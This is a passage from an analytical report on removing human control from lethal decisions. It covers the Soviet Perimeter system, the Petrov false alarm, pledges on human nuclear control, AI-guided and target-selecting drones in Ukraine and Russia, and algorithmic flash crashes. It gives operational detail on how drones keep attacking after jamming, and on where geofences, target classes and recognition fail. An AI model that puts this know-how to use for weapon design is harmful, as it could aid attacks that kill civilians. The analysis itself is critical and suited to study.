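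Perimeter's secrecy weakens the case for it as a deterrent. In 1985 an American president could not be deterred by a system he had never heard of, and might have believed that a decapitating strike would work. Secrecy is less damaging to Yarynich's argument, because the Soviet leaders who had to stay calm knew about the system. But it was still dangerous, because American planners who wanted to keep a war limited might have attacked Soviet communications without realising that this would satisfy one of the conditions for an all-out launch.

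The risk from false sensor readings is lower than under launch on warning, but higher than three separate conditions might suggest, because one event can meet more than one of them. A satellite fault cannot shake the ground outside Moscow, but an earthquake can, and it can also cut cables, although it produces no radiation. The hardest case is a real explosion that isn't an American attack. Suppose that during a crisis a Soviet warhead explodes by accident at a base near Moscow. The blast sets off the sensors and destroys the lines to the General Staff, which has already activated Perimeter because of the crisis. All three conditions on the checklist are then met, and the officers have no working telephone to find out more.

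Perimeter also removes the chance to hold back. The threat of retaliation may prevent an attack, but carrying it out afterwards kills millions of people and saves nobody, except perhaps by destroying weapons that the enemy has yet to fire. A surviving leader might choose a smaller reply or try to negotiate a ceasefire. If that leader has lost contact, Perimeter could start what Blair called a "massive salvo" during the negotiations. The command rockets are in the air for half an hour, but it is unclear whether anyone could cancel an order that missiles had already received.

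Perimeter with officers who could refuse to launch was probably safer than relying on launch on warning alone, but it was less safe than a force that could survive an attack and wait for a living leader to decide.

### Stanislav Petrov and the alarm of September 1983

The best-known evidence for keeping human judgment in nuclear warning dates from 1983, when Soviet engineers were still testing Perimeter. Just after midnight on 26 September, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker south of Moscow that received data from early-warning satellites. The computers reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more, and rated the warning as highly reliable.

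Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm. He thought an American first strike would involve hundreds of missiles, not five. Ground radars had detected nothing, and he knew the satellite system was new and had problems. Soviet investigators later concluded that the satellites had misidentified sunlight on high clouds as rocket exhaust.

Petrov's first reason was that nobody starts a nuclear war with five missiles, and the computers had not been programmed to consider this. This is the strongest point for having a person there, because programmers cannot list every circumstance that would make a warning implausible. Petrov also understood how the equipment could fail. He later said he had been far from certain, and that colleagues with purely military training might have reported an attack. This fits Hawley's conclusion about Patriot that a badly trained crew adds little to an automatic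 system.

Petrov's case shows that a highly rated warning can be wrong for a reason its designers missed, and that a person with outside knowledge can notice the error. One case cannot show how often people get such decisions right. The crew of the *Vincennes* had accurate data and still shot down an airliner. Petrov also could not launch anything, and his superiors might have waited for the radars even if he had reported an attack, so accounts that say he prevented a war single-handedly overstate his role.

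The false alarm Petrov faced is also hard to use as evidence against Perimeter. Sunlight on clouds would not have triggered Perimeter's sensors, so the system would not have reacted that night even if it had been activated. The officers in the globe would also have had much less information than Petrov. He could consult the radar crews and his superiors, but they would receive authority only after losing contact with their own superiors.

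### A proposal for an American Dead Hand

In August 2019, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American specialists in nuclear deterrence, published "America Needs a 'Dead Hand'" on the website *War on the Rocks*. They argued that hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles would soon leave a president too little time to detect an attack, decide and send orders. They considered alternatives, including a force better able to retaliate after an attack and earlier warning of the enemy's preparations. They suggested an automated system based on artificial intelligence that would detect an attack, choose the response and direct the forces, according to decisions people had made in advance.

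This went further than Perimeter as Yarynich described it. Perimeter waits for explosions and then for officers to act, whereas a system meant to launch before the incoming missiles land has to act on warning alone. If such a system had acted on the satellite data Petrov received, it could have started a war.

Luke O'Brien replied on the same website the next month that an American Dead Hand "should remain a dead issue". Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who then led the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, strongly supported military AI but said that nuclear command and control was the one area where he would pause. A basic difficulty is that engineers would have to train and test the software on exercises and simulations, because there has never been a war in which both sides used nuclear weapons.

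Other ways of surviving a first strike also weaken the proposal. An attack that destroyed Washington would leave the American submarines at sea hidden, and they don't need to fire within minutes. They do need an order, and for that the United States has relied on airborne command posts and, at least from the 1950s to the mid-1980s, on authority given to commanders. Until 1991 it also had its own command rockets, but crews launched them. Britain relies on sealed letters in which the prime minister tells submarine captains what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. A captain has far longer than a few minutes to establish that this has happened.

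Under these arrangements, a general or captain with authority to launch could misuse it. Blair wanted Washington to revoke such delegation and Moscow to dismantle Perimeter. Still, if the worry is that the president will have too little time, making the forces and the chain of command harder to destroy addresses it more directly than automating the decision does.

### What states have promised

Several nuclear powers have since promised to keep people in control, in wording that differs more than it first appears to.

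| Commitment | What it covers | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain and France, July 2022 | Human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions on nuclear use | Political |
| Britain's policy on defence AI, June 2022 | Human political control of its nuclear weapons at all times | National policy |
| US Nuclear Posture Review, October 2022 | A human in the loop for actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use | National policy |
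| Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Political |
| US defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 | AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out the president's nuclear decisions | Statement of policy in law |

The three Western governments made their joint statement at a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It applies to warning systems as well as the launch order, because it covers actions that inform a decision. The statement the US and Chinese presidents made in Lima is narrower. Under it, software could produce the warning, rank the options and recommend one, and a president who agreed within a minute would still have made the decision. But it was the two countries' first joint statement of this kind, and it did not require them to agree on anything else in arms control.

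None of these texts specifies who the human must be or how much time that person needs. Because Perimeter includes human officers, it might satisfy a promise of "human control", but it would hardly meet Britain's standard of political control unless the leaders' earlier activation of the system counts. A later American president can also replace a posture review without asking Congress. The provision in the 2025 act is harder to discard, but it states a policy without making automated launch a crime or cutting off money for it.

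In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed a firmer rule. Its draft defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2027 would prohibit the military from using autonomy or AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon" (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). Members of both parties had sought such a ban in 2023. The clause would still allow AI to help choose nuclear targets, which a separate bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would forbid. The House committee's version of the defence act was less detailed and left more to the Pentagon.

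It is unconfirmed whether the ban survived the negotiations between the two chambers. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) did not mention it when announcing the negotiated text on 8 December. The procurement and research sections of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) include no such ban, but Congress normally deals with nuclear forces much later in the act. Even if the ban did survive, it was not yet law on 8 December, because the negotiated bill still had to pass Congress.

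Russia does not appear to have made a comparable promise. Under its published nuclear doctrine, the president decides on the use of nuclear weapons, and a leader who activates Perimeter has arguably made that decision. Russian politicians also use the system as a threat. In July 2025, Dmitry Medvedev, a former president, reminded Donald Trump of the Dead Hand during an exchange of insults online. Trump responded the next day by announcing that he had ordered two nuclear submarines to move.

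Even a Russian promise would be hard to check. Inspectors can count missiles and silos, but whether officers decide on a launch or only turn keys depends on training, orders and software that no nuclear power is likely to show another. The American, British, French and Chinese promises have the same problem. A government could keep its promise for years and then remove the human step in a crisis without outsiders knowing.

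## Drones in Ukraine that attack after the radio link is lost

Drone crews in Ukraine lose contact with their drones every day. Many attack drones there are first-person-view (FPV) drones, small quadcopters that a pilot steers into a target while watching video from an onboard camera. A jammer transmits noise on the same radio frequencies as the drone, and the pilot loses the video, the controls or both. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which draws on dozens of interviews, describes two kinds of Russian jamming. Portable jammers protect valuable equipment within about 200 to 300 metres, while larger ones cover wide areas, including a strip some 60 kilometres wide along the border. Ukraine's own jammers often disrupt its drones too.

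Portable jammers cut a drone's radio link during its final approach. At 20 metres a second, a drone takes 15 seconds to cross the last 300 metres, and a pilot who loses the video there can only hope that the target stays still. Even when the link works, the video can lag by two or three seconds, in which time a van travelling at 60 kilometres an hour moves 33 to 50 metres. Pilots told CSIS that cheap FPV drones mostly succeed in only 10 to 15 per cent of missions. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) quotes Jakub Jajcay, a Slovak volunteer who served with an FPV team until early 2025 and ended up "a bit disillusioned".

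Jamming therefore extended the argument from reach to drones only a few kilometres from their pilots.

### How terminal guidance works

Terminal guidance is onboard software that steers a weapon through the last part of its flight. The pilot flies the drone by radio, finds a target in the video and marks it, typically with a switch that puts a box around it on the screen. The software then looks for the same object in each new camera image, moves the box to match and steers the drone towards whatever is in the box. It doesn't need the radio link to do this, so the drone can complete the attack alone if the link fails. As long as the link survives, the pilot can still make small corrections.

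Such a drone is a semi-autonomous weapon system, because an operator selected the target. Once the target is marked, the operator may be unable to stop the attack. According to CSIS, the software's range for recognising targets has grown from 300 metres to about a kilometre in combat, and two kilometres in ideal conditions. At 20 metres a second, a drone would cover those distances in 15, 50 and 100 seconds. Marking a target from farther away defeats more jamming, but it also leaves more time in which the driver of a targeted vehicle could get out and surrender while nobody can call off the drone.

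The software can also lose track of the target. It follows a pattern in an image and has no information about why the pilot chose it. If a truck passes behind a barn and a similar truck comes out, the software may follow the wrong one. In Euromaidan Press's *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, a programmer with Ukraine's National Guard said that reliability drops quickly when a target is only a few pixels across.

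In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI functions, about half a per cent of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year. According to Axe, large-scale use of these functions on FPV drones began in 2025. Ukraine adopted them partly because of jamming, but also because Russian units hunt drone pilots and Ukraine is short of soldiers. A recruit can learn the automated functions in less than a day, according to CSIS.

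### What the hit rates measure

CSIS found that autonomous navigation, which includes terminal guidance, raised the success rate of attacks from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. Crews could often use one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine.

These figures come from interviews. CSIS writes that several people from different Ukrainian military organisations and companies agreed on them, but the companies had software to sell, and CSIS does not describe a trial comparing similar crews attacking similar targets with and without the software. GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia* had already mentioned 80 per cent in 2024 as a rate the new drones might achieve.

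The software probably helps beginners much more than experts. CSIS reports that highly skilled pilots succeed 30 to 50 per cent of the time without it. Kirichenko (2025) starts from that range and puts the rate with the software at around 80 per cent, roughly double. CSIS's main figures imply a 3.5-fold to eightfold improvement, although CSIS gives "three to four" in its summary.

If 12 per cent of drones hit, a crew needs about eight per hit on average, and if 75 per cent hit, it needs about 1.3. The reported reduction in drones needed is about what these hit rates imply, so it is not independent evidence.

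A hit in these figures means the drone reached what it was steering towards, or often just came within what operators call a reasonable radius of it. The figures don't show how often the target was something other than what the pilot believed, or how often a bystander died. Suppose an army launches 1,000 drones and 2 per cent of hits are on the wrong object, with or without the software. At a 15 per cent hit rate, 150 drones hit and three of them hit the wrong object. At 75 per cent, 750 hit and 15 of them hit the wrong object. The number of mistakes per target destroyed is the same, and fewer drones crash at random. Whether bystanders are safer depends on whether the army launches fewer drones or destroys more targets. Ukraine builds millions of drones a year and is clearly trying to destroy more.

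### Recognising, searching and choosing

With terminal guidance, the pilot still chooses the target. Developers are adding functions that could take over that choice, and people often call drones with any of these functions "AI drones".

| Function | What the software does | What a person still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal guidance | Follows a marked object and steers into it | Which object to attack |
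| Recognition | Labels objects in the picture as tanks, trucks or people | Whether the label is right and whether to attack |
| Area search | Flies over an area looking for objects of certain types | Where to search, and whether to attack what the drone finds |
| Selection without an operator | Picks an object and attacks it | The area, the target types and the launch, all in advance |

Recognition on its own can help a pilot, for example by picking out a camouflaged tank in a forest, as Kramer describes in *Enter the killer robots*. But it classifies things only by how they look. One Ukrainian product in the CSIS study can identify infantry, tanks, artillery, trucks, minivans and civilian cars. Soldiers drive vans and cars too, so identifying a vehicle as a van, like the Russian one a Ukrainian drone is about to hit in Axe's article, does not establish who is inside.

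It is hard to say how well recognition works. An officer in Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces told Euromaidan Press that in battlefield tests, AI-assisted drones regularly missed targets that sharp-eyed pilots could spot, even though developers had trained the software on a lot of battlefield footage. Merlin Hipp, founder of the German company Lancelot Systems, said his company's model identified Russian targets with more than 80 per cent certainty. That figure is the model's confidence score, not the share of its identifications that are correct.

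The error rate also depends on what else is in the area. Suppose the software recognises 80 per cent of military trucks and mistakes 5 per cent of civilian vans for them. On a road with 10 trucks and 100 vans, it would pick out eight trucks and five vans. On a road that civilians have abandoned, it would pick out eight trucks and no vans. A test at the front is therefore weak evidence of how the software would perform near a city.

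A drone that searches an area automatically can still leave the decision to attack to a human, by sending back a picture for approval. If jamming cuts the link, finding a target is useless unless the drone may also attack it without that approval. Jamming therefore gives designers a reason to automate target selection as well as search.

In June 2026 Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's defence minister, announced an interceptor for shooting down Shaheds, the long-range attack drones that Russia sends against Ukrainian cities. It automates 95 per cent of the process, but an operator still selects the target, according to Defence Blog's *Ukraine crosses new line*. Shaheds have no crew, so letting software select them as targets would be one of the safer ways to remove human control, provided that it could tell them from other aircraft.

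### Longer-range drones in 2026

Ukraine's "middle-strike" drones attack supply lines up to 200 kilometres behind the front. Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare* summarises the Defence Ministry's account of how they work. An operator controls the drone until it reaches a designated grid square, where onboard software takes over. The software finds the drone's position by comparing the ground with stored satellite images, looks for military equipment and marks a valid target. The drone then dives at the target.

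The ministry does not mention anyone approving the target at that stage. If nobody does, the drone is an autonomous weapon system, even though a person flew it most of the way. If an operator confirms the marker whenever the link works, the drone becomes one only when the link fails. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026) reports that the Bumblebee, a smaller drone from a company owned by former Google head Eric Schmidt, can similarly work with or without a pilot when an enemy is jamming it.

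Use of these drones has grown quickly. According to The Kyiv Independent's *'Hell is beginning'*, Fedorov said the ministry contracted four times as many middle-strike drones in the first four months of 2026 as in all of 2025. Axe reports that AI-guided versions began striking Russian convoys relentlessly that spring, up to about 240 kilometres behind the front, and thinks they may prove decisive. *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (Kakissis, 2026) reports President Volodymyr Zelensky's warning that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as 2027.

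Ukraine used a version of the same fallback in an earlier operation, when it attacked aircraft parked at Russian air bases in June 2025. Business Insider's *Ukraine says the drones that hit Russian aircraft used AI* reported that the software found and struck targets when a drone lost its signal. The fallback was much safer there than on a supply road, because planners knew where the aircraft were and little else at an air base looks like a bomber.

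Russian crews now paint vehicles with zebra stripes to keep drone software from recognizing them. The ministry says its drones can distinguish decoys from real equipment by shape, surface texture and heat. But if engineers retrain the software to recognize vehicles that look more unusual, it may also misidentify more objects as military vehicles.

### V2U and the Zaporizhzhia strike

Russia's V2U may be the first drone in the war that regularly chooses its own targets. OECD's *Russian AI Drone V2U Autonomously Attacks Civilians in Ukraine* (2025), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, describes it as able to search for, recognise and attack targets without a communication link, and reports that it had hit groups of people, including at markets. According to Frontliner's *How Russia’s approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine*, Ukrainian forces intercepted a V2U near Pokrovsk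 in October 2025. As with the Kargu-2 in Libya, these descriptions of what the drone can do don't establish who or what selected the target in a particular attack.

CSIS contradicts itself about Russia's V2U drone in its 2026 paper on defining autonomy. It first states that nobody has fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy" and that Russia has come closest with the V2U. It later states that Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems" and learning from every engagement.

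The two statements may rest on different definitions. CSIS uses "end-to-end autonomy" to mean that a drone receives a goal and works out everything else, including its route. A V2U that people sent to a chosen search area would not meet that definition but would still be an autonomous weapon system. However, CSIS also calls the V2U "fully autonomous" in the same sentence that describes Russia as merely close. The stronger claim appears where the paper urges the United States to start experimenting at once, so it should probably carry less weight.

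In April 2026, after more than a dozen interviews with developers, soldiers and analysts, Euromaidan Press concluded that no weapon could yet navigate and then detect, select and attack a target, all without a pilot. One Ukrainian developer disagreed in part, saying that both sides had the capability but did not use it widely.

On 6 July 2026, a Molniya, a small Russian fixed-wing drone, killed a 19-year-old student and two men near a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia. Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and forensic investigators concluded that people had programmed the drone to fly to the petrol station and choose its exact target there by itself, most likely a propane tank (Kramer, 2026, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*). It hit a wall on the way and exploded.

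The physical evidence against a remote pilot is fairly good. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), an independent Russian news site's summary of the investigation, reports that the drones had cameras but no antennas. The one that killed the three people was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. But a drone that flies to fixed coordinates doesn't need an antenna either. The evidence that software selected the target comes mainly from the code on the drone's small commercial computer. Ukrainian officials say they could read the code because it was unencrypted, and that it revealed target types such as propane tanks. Reporters photographed the same kind of computer in two other drones, and its maker, Nvidia, confirmed the model, which supports the account but doesn't confirm what the code did.

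Even if the officials are right, people made the most important decision by choosing a civilian petrol station as the target. The software only had to choose an object there, a much smaller task than the Harpy's search for unknown radars. An operator watching video might have seen the student and turned the drone away, but it is hard to be confident of that because the operator's side had chosen a civilian target.

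Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the first CSIS study and co-wrote the second, said this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians. She apparently did not count the earlier reports about markets as documented. A Ukrainian defence adviser, quoted in NV's *Russia adding AI to Molniya drones, Shahed integration next*, thought the system on the Molniya looked very similar to the V2U's. Russia may therefore be moving the same software to a drone it uses in larger numbers.

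### The "Terminator mode" test

The best-known claim that a Ukrainian drone killed people on its own concerns a 2024 test. *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (Small Wars Journal, August 2026), by the researcher Gerald Mako, describes ten drones that cut their communications link and reportedly had "full authority to select, strike, and kill targets". The story comes from New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time*, which appeared on 10 June 2026 and relied on Alexander Kokhanovskyy, the owner of a Ukrainian drone company.

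According to Kokhanovskyy, who was not present, a Ukrainian unit near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar launched ten quadcopters in what he called "Terminator mode". They flew three to five kilometres to a designated section of the front and then attacked whatever they found, with no video and no link to the crew. AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* quotes him as saying, "Everything it sees will be killed." Glavnoe's *No operator and no communication* adds that the unit then sent piloted drones to check the results, which he described as "a couple of soldiers and one truck".

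The test is plausible, because both armies already had most of the technology and Kokhanovskyy described something that Ukraine's rules appear to forbid. But he sells drones and wants those rules changed. His account is second-hand, and the piloted drones arrived after the attack, on a part of the front where other weapons could have killed the same soldiers. If each quadcopter could attack only once, the reported results don't explain what happened to about seven of the ten. Video from the piloted drones or the unit's records could settle much of this.

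Others repeated the claim with more certainty. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), published two days after New Scientist's report, said a manufacturer had "confirmed" the killings, though it added "if true". OECD's *Autonomous AI Drones Cause Fatalities in Ukraine Combat Test* (2026), another AI-generated entry, called them the first confirmed case of AI systems killing people in combat. No new witness had come forward, and Mako writes that the Ukrainian government has not confirmed the test and is unlikely to.

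Ukraine officially maintains that it does not field systems that select and attack targets without human involvement, and it has supported UN resolutions that stress the human role in the use of force. Reports differ on what its ban covers. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI-controlled Terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers* describes a ban on fully autonomous targeting of humans in the final stage of an attack. Mako describes a ban on using AI in the final stage of interception. Read literally, that would forbid the terminal guidance that Ukraine buys in large numbers, so the narrower ban described by Tom's Hardware is more likely. CSIS found that Ukraine had no legal or policy definition of an autonomous weapon system, so a commander may struggle to tell what the ban covers. Tom's Hardware also reports that officials were discussing looser rules with defence companies.

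In *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says* (Kramer, 2026), a better-placed witness describes newer tests. Fedorov, interviewed shortly after his dismissal, said that Ukraine had tested a drone that chooses its own targets, with no radio link to a pilot, in strikes on Russian-occupied Crimea, and that nobody was mass-producing it yet. He had just run the ministry, but he is not a neutral source, because he strongly supports such weapons and named this one among the technologies he might work on in the private sector. His statement fits the official position only under the generous reading that testing a weapon in combat does not count as fielding it.

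Kokhanovskyy said his company never used Terminator mode more widely. An academic cited by Tom's Hardware inferred that the 2024 test must have shown that keeping people in the loop is militarily more effective. That may be right, but the ban could also explain why nobody repeated the test.

### How far the safeguards go

The simplest safeguard is a geographic box outside which the drone may not attack. Kokhanovskyy's drones apparently had no other restriction on what they attacked. A box works only if the drone can determine its position, which is difficult when the enemy jams satellite navigation. Comparing the ground with stored images helps, but fresh snow can cause errors. If the estimated position drifts by 2 per cent of the distance flown, it is off by 100 metres after five kilometres, which could put the drone over its own side's trenches. After 200 kilometres without a correction,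 the estimate would be off by four kilometres.

A small quadcopter's short battery life limits how long it can operate, but longer-range drones need a deliberate time limit. A drone flying at 120 kilometres an hour takes 100 minutes to cover 200 kilometres, so the commander's information about who is on the road is already 100 minutes old when the search begins.

Limiting the target class is a stronger safeguard, provided that the class is narrow. In May 2026 Fedorov's aides told Kramer that Ukraine's technology focused mostly on identifying equipment rather than soldiers. "Tank" is a good target class because civilians don't drive tanks. "Vehicle" is a poor one, and "person" is worse. The CSIS study opens with a Russian soldier who saw no Ukrainian soldiers on the battlefield, only drones, until he surrendered. Software that attacks everything it finds would attack a surrendering soldier,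 whereas a pilot watching through the drone's camera can notice raised hands and hold off.

Designers also have to decide what a drone does when it finds no valid target or develops a fault. Returning home means carrying live explosives back over its own troops. A drone that destroys itself leaves nothing for a child or an enemy to pick up, but the explosion could endanger people nearby. Some of the Russian drones in Zaporizhzhia did neither and lay intact after they came down. The Ukrainian ministry's account of its middle-strike drones does not explain what they do in these cases. CSIS describes one guidance system that works only if the crew enters a code before the mission. The code stops an enemy from using a captured drone's targeting function, but it does not protect people on the ground after launch.

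Armies can also restrict these drones to places where they believe there are no civilians. This is fairly realistic along much of the front. Kramer describes a zone, wider than the roughly 29-kilometre range of standard artillery, in which either army can kill anyone who moves. Most people there are soldiers, though some are wounded, some are medics and a few may be residents who refused to leave. The assumption that there are no civilians fails on the roads to Crimea, where civilians live and drive. The military case for letting a drone choose its targets is also stronger there, because a radio link is harder to keep open over longer distances.

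A drone that hunts tanks is a defensible weapon if it is confined to two square kilometres of trenches for 20 minutes and its navigation works, but using it to look for "trucks" along 50 kilometres of highway is not defensible, because its operator cannot know who will be driving them.

Outsiders would have trouble checking whether an army respected any of these limits. Mako points out that a drone with no data link may leave no video or operator's log. Investigators learned as much as they did in Zaporizhzhia because some drones failed to explode and their code was unencrypted. Ukraine encrypts its drone software to stop Russia from copying it, which would also hinder anyone investigating a Ukrainian mistake.

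### Fibre-optic control

A fibre-optic drone unwinds a thin glass cable as it flies. The cable carries the video and the pilot's commands, so there is no radio signal to jam. The pilot can watch the target until impact and turn the drone away at the last moment, which gives the pilot more control than terminal guidance does after a lost link. Both armies use these drones, and Euromaidan Press reports that Russia scaled up production quickly.

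The spool of fibre-optic cable is heavy, which leaves less capacity for explosives or batteries. The cable can catch on trees or break, and it limits how freely the drone can manoeuvre. Fibre solves the problem of jamming, but it doesn't ease the shortage of people, because every drone still needs its own pilot. That pilot has to work within a cable's length of the target while enemy units hunt for pilots.

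Fibre-optic cable weakens the claim that jamming forces an army to let short-range drones choose their own targets. A human crew a few kilometres from the enemy can often pick the target itself, either by controlling the drone through a cable or by marking the target over radio and leaving the last seconds of flight to terminal guidance.

No cable reaches 200 kilometres, but distance alone does not rule out a pilot. Ukraine's Lyutyi drone attacks Russian oil refineries, some more than 1,250 kilometres away, and CSIS found that operators still flew most of its final approach manually. Ukrainian officials would not explain how they kept the link. A refinery is also a fixed target that a person can select weeks in advance. The hardest case is a moving convoy deep behind the front, under heavy jamming. If an army cannot keep a link open there, for example through a relay aircraft, it has to let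 the drone choose its target or leave some convoys alone.

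## Evidence on escalation: a market crash, a wargame and simulated crises

Weapons that attack without approval can react to each other as well as to people. If two hostile forces both have such weapons, an exchange of fire could in principle grow before anyone works out what started it. Nobody has documented a war that began this way, so the evidence for such unintended escalation is indirect and comes from automated trading, wargames and computer simulations.

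### How two sensible rules can run away

In 2011 a researcher in the biologist Michael Eisen's laboratory went to Amazon to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook. Used copies started at $35.54, but the cheaper of the two new ones cost $1,730,045.91. As Eisen explains in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, both sellers were using programs that set their prices automatically.

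Once a day, the seller profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its competitor, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook raised its own price to 1.270589 times profnath's new one. Each daily round therefore multiplied both prices by about 1.268 (0.9983 × 1.270589), so they doubled roughly every three days. The price of bordeebook's copy peaked on 18 April at $23,698,655.93, plus $3.99 for shipping. The next day profnath's price dropped to $106.23, presumably because someone had noticed, and bordeebook's followed to $134.97. At the same growth rate, bordeebook's price would have taken about 51 days to return to its peak.

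Each rule made sense on its own. The first seller, profnath, wanted to be slightly cheaper than its competitor. Eisen guesses that the second seller did not own the book and would have had to buy a copy to fill an order, so it needed a margin. The prices rose only because the two multipliers had a product above one. If profnath had undercut its competitor by 22 per cent instead of a fraction of one per cent, the product would have been 0.99 and both prices would have slowly fallen. Neither seller could have found the problem by checking only its own program.

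Return fire can follow the same arithmetic. Suppose that, on average, one side's drones fire 1.2 missiles for every missile they receive, and the other side's fire 0.9. Each exchange then multiplies the number of missiles by 1.08, even though the second side fires fewer than it receives, and after 60 exchanges a single stray missile has become a volley of about 100. If each exchange takes ten seconds, this happens in ten minutes. If officers have to approve every reply and an exchange takes half an hour, it takes 30 hours, which leaves time for someone to telephone the other side.

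Automation doesn't create the loop in this example, but it leaves people less time to stop it. They also have to notice the loop. Each round of the booksellers' loop took a whole day, but the prices still reached millions of dollars because nobody was watching them.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

The US market crash of 6 May 2010 involved many more programs, and investigators had much better data. Staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the two federal market regulators, released their findings that September in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the findings at length and adds an analysis of trading records from the market where the crash began.

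Share prices were already falling that day, partly because of worries about Greece's finances. By 2:42 p.m. in New York, the Dow Jones average of large American companies was down about 3.9 per cent. It then lost another 573 points in five minutes, according to SEC testimony, leaving it 9.16 per cent below the previous day's close.

At 2:32 a mutual fund company had started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. The company wanted to protect itself against a fall in the price of shares it already owned. The program's target was to sell 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. If other traders panicked and volume tripled, the target would triple too.

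At first, ordinary investors and high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts. Other traders bought the cheap futures and sold the corresponding shares, which spread the fall in prices to the stock market. The fund's program sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes. By 2:45:28, outstanding buy orders covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 per cent of the level at the start of the day.

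At that moment an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused E-mini trading for five seconds. The safeguard checks for cascades of stop orders, which are standing instructions to sell if the price falls to a set level. Each sale can lower the price enough to trigger the next. If a cascade would move the E-mini by more than six index points, about half a per cent, the exchange's computer stops executing trades. Traders can still enter, change or cancel orders, and the market reopens with an auction. When trading resumed at 2:45:33, the price stabilised and soon began to recover. By 3:08 it was almost back to its level before the drop.

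Five seconds was too short for anyone to investigate the crash, but the pause probably helped by letting buyers' orders build up while no sales went through. The recovery that followed does not prove that the pause caused it. The pause also covered only the E-mini market, and the Dow reached its low about a minute and a half after E-mini trading resumed. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from those at 2:40. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) describes a broader rule that the SEC approved in June. If a share's price moved by 10 per cent within five minutes, every US exchange had to stop trading it for the next five.

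The high-frequency programs do not appear to have malfunctioned. Kirilenko and colleagues found that these traders' trading pattern did not change when prices fell. They and slower intermediaries never held a combined net position of more than 6,000 contracts, while the fund was trying to sell 75,000. Following their ordinary rules, they could not absorb an order of that size, and testing any one firm's program would not have revealed this. Researchers still dispute the fund's role. The data company Nanex argued that the fund's program never submitted orders that would trade immediately, but the economists Menkveld and Yueshen found that about half of its orders did.

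### Could there be a "flash war"?

Scharre argues that a similar event could occur in war, a "flash war" in which automated forces escalate too quickly for people to control. CNAS (2018), summarising his argument, notes that regulators can halt trading in a share when its price moves too fast, but that "battlefields lack these fail-safes". Scharre repeated the comparison with market crashes in a December 2025 interview with the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours.

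Breaking Defense (2024) describes a tabletop exercise by Shugart, a retired American submarine commander, and Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution. It was set six years in the future in the South China Sea, where an American carrier group was supporting the Philippines against China. The United States and China both had large forces of uncrewed submarines, surface vessels and aircraft.

But some differences between war and trading make a runaway exchange less likely. A trading program can send another order in milliseconds at almost no cost, whereas a missile takes time to arrive and each side has a limited supply. In the example with multipliers of 1.2 and 0.9, a side with 200 missiles would run out after about 37 exchanges, or six minutes. People would then have to send more by ship or truck. A flash war at sea would therefore probably be a short battle, after which governments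 would decide whether to continue. By then ships would already have been hit, and governments might not know who fired first.

The argument is stronger for cyberattacks because an attacker can copy code without limit. Rodriguez, summarising the same interview with Scharre, writes that logistics slow physical warfare, while cyberwarfare already moves at machine speed.

A loop also needs weapons that attack whatever fired at them. When a defensive gun such as the Phalanx shoots down a missile, the enemy's weapons have nothing new to react to, so two fleets with no other automatic weapons could hardly start a loop. They could start one if each fleet also had drones that automatically attacked the source of incoming fire.

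Other differences make war more dangerous than trading. The Chicago exchange could stop everyone's trades at once because they all passed through its computer, but no institution can halt two armies. Exchanges also cancelled some of the trades of 6 May, whereas nobody can undo the sinking of a ship. And when share prices fall far enough, buyers have a reason to step in and buy sound companies cheaply, but no similar group profits by ending the fighting in a war.

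Trading firms keep their rules secret, as militaries do, but the regulators could obtain records from all sides and reconstruct the crash within five months. After a clash between two automated forces, each government would have half the records and a reason to withhold them. An enemy may also cause the errors deliberately. Americans for Responsible Innovation warns that adversaries can exploit reliance on autonomy by corrupting training data, feeding sensors deceptive inputs or manipulating a system's behavior. Traders may try to deceive each other's programs, but they seldom have an interest in destroying the whole market.

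The crash is good evidence that programs each following their own rules can together produce a result nobody wanted, but it is little help in estimating how likely such a result is between armies.

### RAND's wargame

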